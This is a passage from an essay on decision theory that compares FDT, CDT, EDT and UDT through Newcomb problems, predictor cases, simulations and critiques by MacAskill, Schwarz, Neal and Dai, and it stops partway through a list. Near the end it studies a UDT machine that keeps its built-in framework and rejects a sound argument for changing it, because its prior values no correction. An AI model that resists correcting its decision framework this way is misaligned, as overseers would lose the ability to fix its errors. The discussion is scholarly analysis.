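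Formal work can avoid this difficulty by building the answer into the problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) includes a "dependence function" in its definition of a decision problem, which takes the agent's policy and returns the policies of everything that depends on it. If the agent takes one box with probability π, a copy of her also does so with probability π, while a 99% accurate predictor forecasts one box with probability 0.01 + 0.98π. For a predictor who ignores her, the function is constant. This makes it easier to study what an agent should do once she knows what depends on her, but someone still has to find out which function describes a given predictor.

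### A predictor who only checks nationality

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that most predictors would not run anything like the agent's algorithm. A predictor might go only by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She might instead know how the agent has chosen before, or have painted the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour to make it hard to leave behind. She only has to do slightly better than chance, since EDT favours one box whenever her accuracy is above 50.05%. If FDT treats all these forecasts as mere correlations, it recommends taking both boxes in most of the ways a Newcomb problem could arise.

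The nationality case has to be changed to make it a real Newcomb problem. As a commenter pointed out, an Englishwoman who knows the rule also knows that her box is empty, so even a follower of EDT would take both boxes. She must not know which of her traits the predictor uses, or what people with those traits tend to do.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) describes a case that meets this condition. Norwegians and Italians settled a town, and their descendants still differ in religion, diet and reading. A predictor correctly predicts the choices of 80% of the townspeople, who don't know whether she uses church membership, library loans or bowling scores. EDT recommends taking one box, because the expected payoff is $800,000, compared with $201,000 for taking both. No one in the case models anyone's reasoning, so FDT seems to recommend taking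 both boxes.

FDT's defenders mostly accept this. Levinstein and Soares had already said that someone following FDT should take both boxes if the predictor relies on eye colour. Demski, replying to MacAskill, distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems from functional ones. The transparent problem is functional but not evidential, because the prediction depends on the agent's decision function but her act is no longer evidence about what is in the box. He accepts that other problems are evidential but not functional, and that one should take both boxes in those. Another commenter suggested asking how easily the agent could make the predictor wrong. A predictor who expects all Scots to take one box will be wrong about a Scot who takes both, whereas a predictor who simulated her would have expected her to take both.

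MacAskill thinks FDT then loses much of its motivation, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. That is true of anyone who wants to take one box because people who do so usually leave with a million dollars, as they also do in Neal's town. It is less true of someone who takes one box because she thinks the predictor would have seen through any plan to take both. Either way, FDT's best-known verdict needs the extra premise that the predictor uses a model of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares state Newcomb's problem by saying only that the predictor has been right 99% of the time, and they introduce the model later, when they analyse the problem.

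In practice, the premise may not have to be very probable. Suppose the agent assigns probability c to the forecast depending perfectly on her function, and otherwise thinks the two are unrelated. Taking one box then gains her an average of c × $1,000,000 − $1,000 over taking both, which is positive whenever c is above 0.1%. A follower of FDT would therefore take both boxes only if she were nearly certain that the forecast did not depend on her function, which is often harder to know than a thought experiment suggests.

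### From a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice must change abruptly where nothing important changes. Suppose a physical condition, S, tends to make people take one box and also tends to put money in box B. FDT treats S like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that S leads to money in box B through a person who examines the agent, sees that S will make the agent take one box, and fills box B. MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders would now recommend taking one box, and he finds it arbitrary that a person in the causal chain should matter so much. He also asks what would follow if that person didn't understand what she was doing.

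A MIRI researcher answered that FDT would recommend taking both boxes in each version, because S is still a cause of the decision and not a result of it. This follows from the definition of FDT, which bases its recommendation on whether the contents of the box depend on the agent's function. Neither S nor a person who reads off S is a model of that function.

But MacAskill describes another series of cases in which S itself gradually becomes more complicated until it is a full predictor reasoning about the agent. Under FDT, the agent should take both boxes in the first case and one box in the last, so at some point a tiny physical change must alter what the agent should do. MacAskill finds this very implausible.

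Demski replies that sharp switches occur in every theory that picks the best option. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change in either value can reverse the recommendation. CDT can switch in the same way when the agent is unsure which of two causal structures she is in and the odds change slightly. Another commenter compares the switch to choosing between two hotels while the price of the more expensive one gradually falls.

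These replies work if the agent's probability of dependence rises gradually along the series. With Newcomb's payoffs, FDT switches from two boxes to one when c reaches 0.1%, where the options are worth the same, so it hardly matters which she takes. But if dependence is all or nothing and she knows exactly when it begins, the value of taking one box jumps by as much as a million dollars at a single step. CDT allows such jumps too, since cutting one wire can stop a switch from working. In that case, though, an engineer can identify the wire, but nobody has identified the change that turns a complicated lesion into a model of someone's reasoning.

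### Neal's stages

Neal, who favours CDT, moves from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem in four steps and asks anyone who rejects CDT's answer at the end to say where they start to disagree.

He starts with a case in which a lesion makes people want to smoke. Nearly everyone thinks one should smoke in this case. Many defenders of EDT agree, because a person who notices her craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence.

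In the second case, the lesion affects how people decide, not what they want. Neal imagines that everybody enjoys smoking and believes, at first wrongly, that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. Some people smoke and some refrain. Researchers later find that the correlation does exist, and a randomized trial shows that smoking isn't the cause. Since everyone has the same beliefs and desires, the lesion must be affecting which decision rule people use. People have no craving that would tell them whether they have the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend refraining.

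The third case is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. The predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, and fills every opaque box if most people in the population would take one box. Participants know that the share who would do so is either R or 1 − R, but not which. Someone who starts with even odds and thinks of herself as typical will conclude, if she takes one box, that the probability of a full box is

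0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

EDT therefore recommends taking one box if R is, say, 80%. But either everyone's opaque box is full or nobody's is, so people who take both boxes always get $1,000 more than people who take only one.

The last case is the ordinary Newcomb problem, where forecasts are based on categories of people, as in the town. Neal treats very accurate prediction separately, because he thinks it would require simulating a person's thoughts.

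| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT, according to Neal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion affects desire | Smoke | Smoke, given the tickle defence | Smoke |
| Lesion affects decision rule | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Impersonal Newcomb | Both boxes | One box | Unclear |
| Newcomb with categories | Both boxes | One box | Unclear |
| Newcomb with simulation | One box | One box | One box |

Neal says that in both lesion cases, it makes no difference to the agent whether other people share her decision function. In the two middle Newcomb cases, he thinks FDT may recommend taking both boxes, since the predictor has no model of anyone, or only one, because the forecasts are based on earlier participants' choices. Those participants also had decision functions, so supposing a different output for the agent's function might mean supposing different choices for them. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical"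 and does not pursue it.

The idea is less far-fetched if some of those participants really did use her function. Suppose 20% of the population in the impersonal problem decide exactly as she does, while 40% would take one box regardless and 40% would take both. If her function returns "one box", 60% take one box and every opaque box is full. If it returns "both boxes", only 40% take one box and the opaque boxes are empty. This is the twin prisoner's dilemma with many twins, and a follower of FDT should take one box. If only 1% share her function and the rest aren't almost evenly split, her output can't change the majority, so she should take both.

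Demski had suggested something similar about MacAskill's Scots. Perhaps 10% of them grew up with a certain fairy tale, and that tale is part of why the agent takes both boxes. If she had taken one box, those 10% might have too, though this might not be enough to change the forecast. FDT's advice in these cases therefore depends on how many people count as making the same decision, and it is hard to see how anyone would count them.

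Neal argues that FDT is superfluous when the prediction is made by simulation. If the simulation is conscious, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real participant. If she considers both equally likely and cares about the real participant's winnings, a follower of CDT expects to gain ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500 by taking one box. Neal is unsure whether there is a middle ground, where a model is too good to count as sorting people into categories but not good enough to be conscious.

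Neal restricts the problem to human beings, which sets aside computer programs. A predictor can sometimes prove from a program's code that it will return "one box" without running it, so the program has no reason to suspect that it is inside a simulation. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, and FDT recommends taking one. This seems to meet Neal's challenge for programs, but the challenge is harder to meet for people. A friend who knows someone well can often guess what she will do, but it is unclear whether the friend is modelling her reasoning or remembering what people like her usually do.

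### Two calculators

It may be unclear which algorithm a physical system runs, even when the system is a machine. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows the same digits with the opposite sign, such as −7336 instead of 7336. If the minus sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If a minus sign abroad marks a positive number, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which it is. Whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and therefore what FDT advised, would then depend on how one chose to read the predictor's symbols.

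A commenter answered that the labels don't matter. If the agent says "two boxes" and her simulation says "deux boîtes", she can still see what follows from each output and choose the better pair. The definition of subjunctive dependence supports this answer. On either reading of the minus sign, both displays depend on 6288 + 1048, and a different sum would have changed both. The two calculators don't need to run the same algorithm, just as the scribe doesn't need to run the calculator's.

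MacAskill's broader point is harder to answer. On most accounts, a physical system runs a computation if one can map the system's states onto the computation's states. With enough freedom in choosing the map, almost any system runs almost any computation. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm in this way, she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different output, and that difference could outweigh the contents of the boxes. Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this result, and calls it one of the main obstacles to finding one.

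One reader who replied to Bentham's Bulldog thought that the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation could settle such cases. Chalmers describes a computation by the states of many separate parts and the rules by which they change. A physical system implements the computation only if its parts correspond to those parts and its causal workings would make it follow the rules from every state it could be in, not just the states it passes through. This would exclude most accidental matches. Someone might label a year of economic data so that it mirrors one run of the agent's algorithm, but the match would almost certainly fail if the algorithm had received another input. A distant calculator that nobody here built would pass, because it would also get other sums right.

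Philosophers dispute whether Chalmers's conditions exclude every trivial case, and FDT would need a modified version even if they do. The conditions distinguish systems by their internal organization, while Yudkowsky and Soares want two calculators of different designs to count as computing the same function. An agent who compares only outputs has to decide how many inputs to compare. Any two people who take one box in Newcomb's problem give the same output for that input, even if one reasoned carefully and the other tossed a coin.

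Demski's main reply is that he already needs there to be a fact about which computations a system runs. On a computational view of the mind, whether an animal is suffering depends on which computations its brain runs, so anyone who denies that there is such a fact has to give up that view. This gives people who hold the view a reason to accept the fact. Many of FDT's supporters hold it, but MacAskill need not. A theory of suffering also needs to determine only whether a brain runs the right sort of computation, while FDT must determine when two slightly different systems are similar enough for a change in one to mean a change in the other. Demski adds that Bayesians already accept that different people can describe a problem with different probabilities, so judgements about dependence could be subjective too, though he grants that more indeterminacy is worse than less.

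Bentham's Bulldog presents a paradox in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to her until they faced each other, and he defects. If she also defects, they were running the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they were running different algorithms, so she should have defected. The paradox depends on letting their choices determine whether the algorithms are the same. If their earlier make-up determines this instead, the reasoning is not circular. Either they share a function and will make the same choice unless one of them makes a mistake, or they never shared one. This solution requires there to be a fact about their earlier make-up that determines whether they share a function.

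### Using correlations between algorithms

Most real cases involve similar algorithms rather than identical ones. Bentham's Bulldog asks what a brother, or the next version of an AI model, would decide if one's own algorithm had a different output. An obvious answer is to use conditional probabilities. The agent compares how much she would expect to get if she learned that her algorithm returns "one box" with how much she would expect if she learned that it returns "both boxes". She then doesn't need to know whether anyone else runs the same algorithm.

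Bentham's Bulldog argues that this turns FDT into updateless EDT. If the agent conditions on her decision rule before taking any observations into account, that is correct by definition, since she then maximizes the quantity E[U ∣ R] that MacDermott and colleagues assign to updateless EDT. The advice changes too. Suppose half the population has the smoking lesion, and the algorithm returns "smoke" in 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. With the cancer rates and payoffs used earlier:

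| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the output | $109,000 | $892,000 |
| Setting the output, as FDT does | $501,000 | $500,000 |

So the agent who conditions refrains from smoking, which is the verdict FDT's supporters criticize EDT for reaching. She would also take one box when the predictor bases its prediction only on a gene.

MacDermott and colleagues could set such cases aside as possibly ill-defined, but Neal's second lesion case makes that harder. Although far-fetched, his story explains how a lesion could correlate with people's decision rules when no craving reveals it. Someone willing to refrain from smoking in that case can accept the collapse into updateless EDT and stop worrying about which systems share an algorithm. That may suit Dai, who prefers some form of conditioning anyway, but accepting it would give up what Yudkowsky and Soares say distinguishes FDT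 from EDT.

Bentham's Bulldog considers a repair in which the agent uses conditional probabilities only for the outputs of other algorithms. A lesion isn't an algorithm, so the agent could smoke. But the blogger then describes a case where an algorithm checks for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her output is now evidence about that algorithm's output, so she refrains again.

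A defender could try to separate the reasons why two outputs are correlated. The checking algorithm's output matches the agent's because the lesion affects both. Once she takes as given whether the lesion is present and how the checker works, she learns nothing more about the checker's output from her own. With two calculators, by contrast, someone who knows their circuits and the numbers entered, but hasn't done the sum, can still learn from one display what the other will show. The agent could therefore hold the physical facts fixed and count only the correlation that remains because she hasn't finished the calculation.

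This rule gives the answers FDT's supporters want in the checker, gene and twin cases, and it allows for degrees of similarity. But it works only while she doesn't know the relevant mathematics. If she can compute the forecast before she chooses, as in Agent Simulates Predictor, no correlation remains and she takes both boxes.

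## The claim that these theories earn more

Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of logical counterfactuals, but they think FDT is the better theory anyway because its followers get more of what they want. They call this the argument from utility. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In every fair problem, followers of FDT get at least as much utility as followers of CDT or EDT, and in some they get more.
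2. The correct theory of rational choice is the one whose followers get the most utility in fair problems.
3. So FDT is a better candidate than CDT or EDT.

To support the second premise, they imagine a parent who learns that a beloved daughter follows FDT. They think defenders of every theory should welcome the news, and joke that anyone who still preferred another theory would have to hide decision theory textbooks from loved ones.

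### More utility, counted from where?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between several measures of success. Sometimes they seem to mean what an agent gets over her life, and sometimes her average over many repetitions of one problem. They also refer to utility "in expectation", without saying when to calculate it, and to how well the agent would do in other possible worlds.

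These measures rank the theories differently in the transparent Newcomb problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and both agents take the $1,000 if they find box B empty.

| What one measures | Follower of FDT | Follower of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain before the forecast | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Average gain if the whole problem repeats, forecast included | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Average gain if she keeps finding both boxes full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
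| Gain in the possible worlds where box B is empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |

How much an agent gains over a lifetime depends on what other situations it meets. A follower of FDT comes out $979,010 ahead on average in one game with the transparent boxes, but MacAskill points out that she would do better with any other theory in a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake. He also answers the story about the daughter. If she faced a long-dead predictor's opaque boxes and he didn't know what was in them, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he did know, he would hope that she followed CDT, which would get her an extra $1,000.

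MacAskill doesn't see why an agent's success in other possible worlds should count in a theory's favour. He adds that CDT and EDT could also do well by this standard, depending on which worlds one is allowed to pick.

Schwarz grants in *On Functional Decision Theory* that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. In a 2019 comment, he prefers a test that compares how agents do across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how those problems came about. Selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that test. They pay the blackmailer $1 and avoid ruin, and the test doesn't penalize them because blackmailers target them more often. Schwarz says he can't prove that his test is better.

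An agent gets credit for the situations her disposition brings about only if we count her earnings from before the forecast rather than from the moment of choice. The two sides already disagreed about whether she should get that credit in Bomb and in counterfactual mugging, so neither way of counting is neutral, and comparing totals can't settle the dispute.

### Which problems are fair

The argument needs the word "fair" because anyone can invent a problem in which followers of a given theory do badly. Schwarz imagines someone who offers followers of FDT a choice between bad and worse options, and followers of CDT very good ones. A commenter on his post replied that no theory can protect its followers from being punished for following it, so the example hardly counts against FDT.

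Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her actual and counterfactual behaviour in that problem. They admit they can't define the class precisely. Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, followers of EDT will often do better than followers of FDT. A follower of CDT will object that even the ordinary Newcomb problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which is outside the agent's control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which followers of FDT do better in many fair problems, but he thinks it is "tailored to FDT".

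On a reading that looks less tailored, a problem is fair if it treats any two agents alike whenever they would do the same things in it, whatever their reasons. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, since the predictor would give the million to someone who takes one box out of superstition. The problem in which someone punishes followers of FDT is unfair, because he would punish them even if they acted exactly like everyone else.

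But this reading doesn't make the first premise true. Schwarz's Procreation case, in which the agent's father has already made his choice, also passes the test. Anyone who remains childless is happy, while a follower of FDT has a child and is miserable.

MacAskill also thinks it begs the question to say that FDT does better in the classic cases, because defenders of each theory think their own choice has the higher expected utility. He is right about expected utility, but nobody disputes that one-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with more money, and the argument from utility can start from that. It then depends on the second premise to show that the richer agents are the rational ones.

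### The best policy in a game tree

Demski states the claim more exactly using prior-optimality, the standard he used to defend FDT's choice in Bomb. UDT meets this standard in one-player games, and drawing such a game as a tree shows why.

A game tree starts at a single point, the root, and branches wherever chance or the player determines what happens next. Every path from the root ends in a payoff. Sometimes the player cannot tell which of several decision points she has reached, and her policy must then assign the same act to all of them.

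One can write the transparent Newcomb problem in this form by having the agent move twice. She moves first inside the predictor's model, where she seems to see two full boxes, and later in front of the real boxes. If those are both full, she can't tell the two situations apart. Chance makes the forecast wrong 1% of the time. She has four policies:

- One box if B is full, both if it is empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
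- One box in either case: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes in either case: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000
- Both boxes if B is full, one if it is empty: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010

UDT selects the first. No other theory can do better from the root, because every player follows some policy and UDT picks the one with the highest value. The proof is short because the result nearly restates what UDT tells an agent to do. But the result does give the claim a definite meaning, which MacAskill had found missing.

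The result also depends on how one draws the tree. Suppose the tree treats the predictor's model as a chance event rather than as one of the agent's own moves. Box B is then full with some fixed probability q, and taking both boxes when it is full earns q × $1,000 more on average than taking one, so UDT would take both. Whoever draws the tree must therefore already know what depends on the agent's decision, and FDT's graphs leave that same problem unsolved.

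Demski says the result doesn't cover uncertainty about mathematics or games with more than one player. In such games, UDT can do worse even by simple measures.

### A few defectors among many cooperators

Dai describes such a case in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. A population consists of many UDT agents and a few CDT agents, and nobody knows which are which. When randomly paired agents play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the CDT agents do better.

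To see why, suppose that 90% of the agents follow UDT, and that everyone knows this. Two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Each UDT agent treats her choice as settling what all the other UDT agents do, so she compares:

- Cooperate: 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4
- Defect: 4, because everyone then defects

The UDT agent cooperates and expects 6.4. A CDT agent defects and expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The CDT agent has no extra information and hasn't deceived anyone. With these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 3 whatever the opponent does, so the CDT agents stay 3 ahead for as long as the UDT agents cooperate.

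The UDT agents keep cooperating as long as they make up more than half of the population. If richer agents have more offspring, the CDT agents' share will therefore grow until the population is evenly split. The UDT agents then start defecting, and everyone gets 4, although each agent would have got 7 if all of them had been UDT agents.

This weakens one of the main arguments for the new theories, that CDT agents would give up CDT as soon as they could. A CDT agent in this population would lose 3 per game by becoming a UDT agent, so he doesn't want to change. A UDT agent doesn't want to change either, because she assumes the others would change with her and they would all end up with 4.

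A defender of UDT can say that 9.4 was never available to her. If she had defected, the agents who reason like her would have defected too, and the CDT agents are richer only because they meet opponents whose choices don't vary with their own. That is correct, but followers of CDT explain their smaller winnings in Newcomb's problem in much the same way. They say that the predictor filled the box for one-boxers and left it empty for followers of CDT, so the million was never available to them. Someone who dismisses this explanation as an excuse in Newcomb's problem can't easily use it here.

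No theory could earn the most in every population. One population might consist of programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, and another of slightly different programs that do the same. A newcomer can be an exact copy of only one kind, so it can get cooperation in only one of the two populations.

Dai suggests that, given this case, MIRI may have been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance, and might have interested more philosophers by arguing that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realized.

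### Letting the theories compete

The payoffs above come from computer simulations in Noah Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. In the first, 10,000 agents play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, 100 times per generation. At the start, a third always defect, as followers of CDT would, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. After each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents, choosing high earners more often, and removes 1%, choosing low earners more often. It also gives 0.1% of the agents a new type at random.

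Topper's agents, unlike Dai's, get a signal about whom they are facing, and it is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent. In the first generation they expect to earn 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, and they go on to take over the population.

Topper says that followers of FDT can do better than followers of CDT in this set-up, but never worse. Their advantage comes from the signal. When it is 90% accurate, a follower of FDT mistakes a defector for another follower of FDT only 5% of the time, so defectors can rarely exploit her. When Topper lowers the accuracy to 60% or less, the followers of FDT always defect and do no better than the others. At around 65%, they eventually take over.

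The followers of FDT also take over when the defectors start with a majority of about nine to one, and Topper concludes that CDT is open to invasion and FDT is not. But if he turns off mutation, which randomly changes agents' types, the ratio stays at about nine to one. By his account, the followers of FDT begin to cooperate with each other only when the two groups are about equal. Their success after that point is real, but until then they defect and earn the same as everyone else. Their numbers grow in that period because mutation pushes any lopsided population towards an even split.

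Topper's second simulation uses the transparent Newcomb problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a 99% accurate predictor. A follower of FDT expects 9,910 per game and a follower of CDT expects 1,100, so FDT spreads very fast, even in a population that starts without any followers of it. When Topper draws the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly takes over in three of six runs. In all three, the predictor is right at least 68.9% of the time.

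In the third, each agent guesses a number between 0 and 100, trying to match two-thirds of the average guess. Topper has the followers of CDT ignore one another when they estimate the average. In a population split equally among followers of CDT, followers of FDT and random guessers, a follower of CDT guesses 23.68 and a follower of FDT guesses 21.05, which is exactly right. Topper admits that his version of CDT is rather shallow here. Nothing in CDT prevents an agent from predicting what other followers of CDT will guess, so we can learn little about the theory from this result.

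The simulations give a fair picture of which dispositions spread when others can partly see them. Topper expects too much in hoping that they will also dissolve some of the philosophical questions about what it means to be rational. The agents with the highest total payoff reproduce most, however they came to face their situations, and Schwarz already accepts that followers of FDT can do well by that measure.

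### When a theory affects more than the act

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, takes the point of view of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, perhaps through education. The best theory is then the one that would give the population the highest average utility.

Sjölander describes each problem by a set of equations in which every variable depends on its causes and on an independent random term. Two of the variables are the agent's decision theory and her beliefs about the world. The results rest on two assumptions:

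- The beliefs that a theory tells the agent to use are correct.
- Her theory affects her utility only through the act it leads her to choose.

Given these, Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as any theory that has everyone perform the same act, which includes EDT. A third theory, which Sjölander calls personal decision theory, does at least as well as any other. An agent who follows it maximizes what she herself would get, not the average for her population. If smoking would make most people happier but make her miserable, she doesn't smoke, while a follower of CDT, as Sjölander defines it, does.

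The last theorem is less surprising than it sounds. By the first assumption, a follower of personal decision theory knows exactly what each act would bring her. If her theory can affect her only through her act, she can't do better than to choose the best act.

Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because the predictor may respond to the agent's theory as well as to other facts about her. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to forecast "both boxes" if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. Then:

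average under CDT − average under EDT = x − z × Δ

CDT does better if Δ is below x/z, which is 0.1% with the usual prizes. If the theory completely determines the forecast, Δ is 1 and followers of EDT get $999,000 more. If the predictor uses only traits that a change of theory wouldn't affect, such as age and education, Δ is 0 and followers of CDT get $1,000 more. Sjölander doesn't discuss how FDT would do, but the same formula applies to any theory under which everyone takes one box, provided the forecast depends only on which act a theory prescribes.

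The second assumption would also be a natural definition of a fair problem. It excludes problems in which someone punishes followers of FDT, but it also excludes any Newcomb problem in which the predictor responds to the agent's theory, and so removes the best-known example from the argument from utility.

### Rational acts and useful dispositions

Many of these results concern what kind of agent it is useful to be, and MacAskill thinks that is a different question from which act is rational. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by being kind and almost never lying than by calculating the consequences of every act.

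MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which procedure would leave an agent best off over her life, and then calling an act right if it follows from that procedure. CDT and EDT assess acts directly, so he finds it odd to compare them with FDT as if they were rivals. He adds that none of the three would be the best procedure for a person, because no brain could carry out their calculations at every moment.

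This answers the joke about hiding textbooks, since it isn't strange for a true theory to be a bad guide for some people. But the comparison with chess isn't perfect. Good rules of thumb usually lead a player towards checkmate, but whenever both transparent boxes are full, a person disposed to take only one will do what MacAskill considers wrong.

MacAskill assesses both acts and characters as part of a view he calls global CDT, which applies CDT to everything one might assess. He says the right act in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect, at least if the other player would spend the money badly. But the right sort of person to be may still be someone who cooperates, if she will face many such dilemmas, or if others can tell what she is like and treat her accordingly. He holds that when she cooperates, her act is irrational but the disposition it comes from is rational to have.

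Global CDT agrees with FDT about what sort of person to be as long as being that sort of person has good effects. They disagree when the forecast already exists, because becoming a one-boxer then can't change how much money is in the boxes.

Schwarz would keep CDT and change what agents care about, as he did with the proud blackmail victim. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose Twinky minds her clone's years as much as her own, so that she counts the total:

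| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Twinky confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

Silence is never worse and may be much better, so she can follow CDT and stay silent. To design a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would build one that follows CDT and cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. Topper disagrees, because he thinks people face something like the transparent Newcomb problem whenever others can partly tell how trustworthy they are and treat them better for being trustworthy.

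An agent who cared about everyone equally would do badly in Topper's simulation. She would add her opponent's payoff to her own and so cooperate with everybody, like the cooperators who earned only 3.1. To earn as much as a follower of FDT, she would have to care mainly about those likely to care about her. Still, Schwarz's suggestion makes it harder to argue from the success of cooperative people to the truth of FDT, since a different theory, combined with different desires, could explain the same behaviour.

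### Commitment instead of rationality

A July 2026 proposal on LessWrong goes further towards MacAskill's view while keeping FDT's advice. It suggests that people who defend FDT have really been doing "commitment theory". Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study which commitments it is good to have made. A person makes one general commitment, as early as she can, to act from then on as she would have wanted to bind herself to act. In Bomb she takes Left out of loyalty to that commitment, whether or not the choice is rational.

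Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept this, since they offer FDT as a theory of rational choice. If defenders of FDT did accept it, they and their critics could agree about much of Parfit's hitchhiker. Their remaining disagreement would be partly about whether "rational" should describe the useful commitment or the act that leaves the agent best off once in the city.

The proposal also works best for people who commit in time. If an updateful person first hears of Omega's game after the coin has landed tails, the best commitment still open to her, by her own standards, binds her for all later coins but lets her keep her $100 this time. A follower of UDT in the same position pays, so the two still disagree about what to do now.

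## Whether building in a better theory repeats the original mistake

A person committed to updateless reasoning can reconsider if someone shows her that it was a mistake, but a machine built to reason that way might never do so. Wei Dai raised this worry in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), about a year after he proposed UDT.

Dai was puzzled that human beings are any good at philosophy, since the ability has no obvious evolutionary advantage. Decision theory was his main example of progress. People once had no concept of probability. They learned to calculate the expected values of gambles, and later came up with subjective probability, Bayesian updating and the universal (Solomonoff) prior. By 2010 Dai thought that even the combination of these last three ideas was probably wrong or incomplete. He argued that an agent programmed with it could be highly intelligent and still be unable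 to realize that its prior was wrong or that updating is sometimes a mistake.

Suppose somebody finds a box that really is a halting oracle. The universal prior covers only computable hypotheses, and no program can do what the box does, so the prior gives no weight to the truth about it. After a million right answers, a person might begin to believe that the box is an oracle, but an agent using this prior would only look for longer and longer programs that happen to give the same answers.

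One can set out the argument like this:

1. An agent with a fixed framework judges every proposal by that framework, including proposals to change it.
2. The frameworks that careful people found most convincing in the past were faulty.
3. So the one they find most convincing now is probably faulty too.
4. An agent that judges by a faulty framework can't see the fault.
5. So an agent with today's best framework built in would probably keep a fault that it couldn't see.

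Critics of UDT will dispute the history, because they don't think anyone has discovered that updating is a mistake. But this offers a builder little reassurance, because if the critics are right, some of the people who thought hardest about decision theory convinced themselves of a false theory and might have built it in. The fourth premise is more doubtful, because agents can sometimes find fault with their own theories.

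### A machine that reads an objection

Suppose a UDT machine reads a brilliant argument that agents should update. It treats the text as one more input and responds with whatever policy looks best from its prior. If its policy were to switch to an updateful theory on reading such an argument, it would refuse to pay if it then met Omega, with the usual fair coin. By its prior, switching is worth $0 in that game and staying updateless is worth $4,950, so it stays updateless. The soundness of the argument doesn't affect this calculation, because the machine's utility function assigns no value to having the correct decision theory.

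The machine would accept other arguments. If the text showed that its model of Omega was inaccurate, the machine would correct the model, because doing so would earn more in expectation under its prior.

Dai himself has come to doubt UDT. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he lists seven problems that nobody, as far as he knew in 2023, had definitively solved, and he is no longer sure "whether UDT is even on the right track". The list includes self-regarding values, commitment races, logical counterfactuals and the few defectors who prosper among cooperators. He also finds game theory generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.

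Another problem concerns anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists or finds oneself in a certain position. Suppose a fair coin determines how many copies of a woman wake up in identical rooms, one on heads and two on tails. Each copy can pay $6 for a ticket that pays $10 if the coin landed tails. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who wakes up there should give tails a probability of 1/2 or 2/3. The ticket is a bad buy at 1/2 and a good one at 2/3. UDT keeps the prior probability of 1/2, and its answer depends on what she cares about:

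- The copies' total winnings: 0.5 × (−$6) + 0.5 × 2 × $4 = $1, so she buys
- The copies' average winnings: 0.5 × (−$6) + 0.5 × $4 = −$1, so she refuses

A dispute about what to believe has become a difference in preferences. Dai doesn't know whether that is right, or where the preferences are supposed to come from. Programmers can't leave the question open as philosophers can, because they have to give the machine one utility function or the other, and the machine will then keep it. Most of the problems on Dai's list are gaps rather than known errors, but programmers who fill a gap with a guess may make a permanent error.

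### What a causal agent would change about itself

CDT can recommend its own replacement, as Soares and Fallenstein's agent with the copied code illustrates. One can adapt Sjölander's formula for populations to show exactly what such an agent would change. Let Δ be how much a rewrite that makes the agent take one box would raise the chance of a forecast of "one box". By CDT's standard, the rewrite is worth Δ × $1,000,000 − $1,000:

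- If a 99% accurate predictor will read the code tomorrow, Δ is 0.98 and the rewrite gains $979,000.
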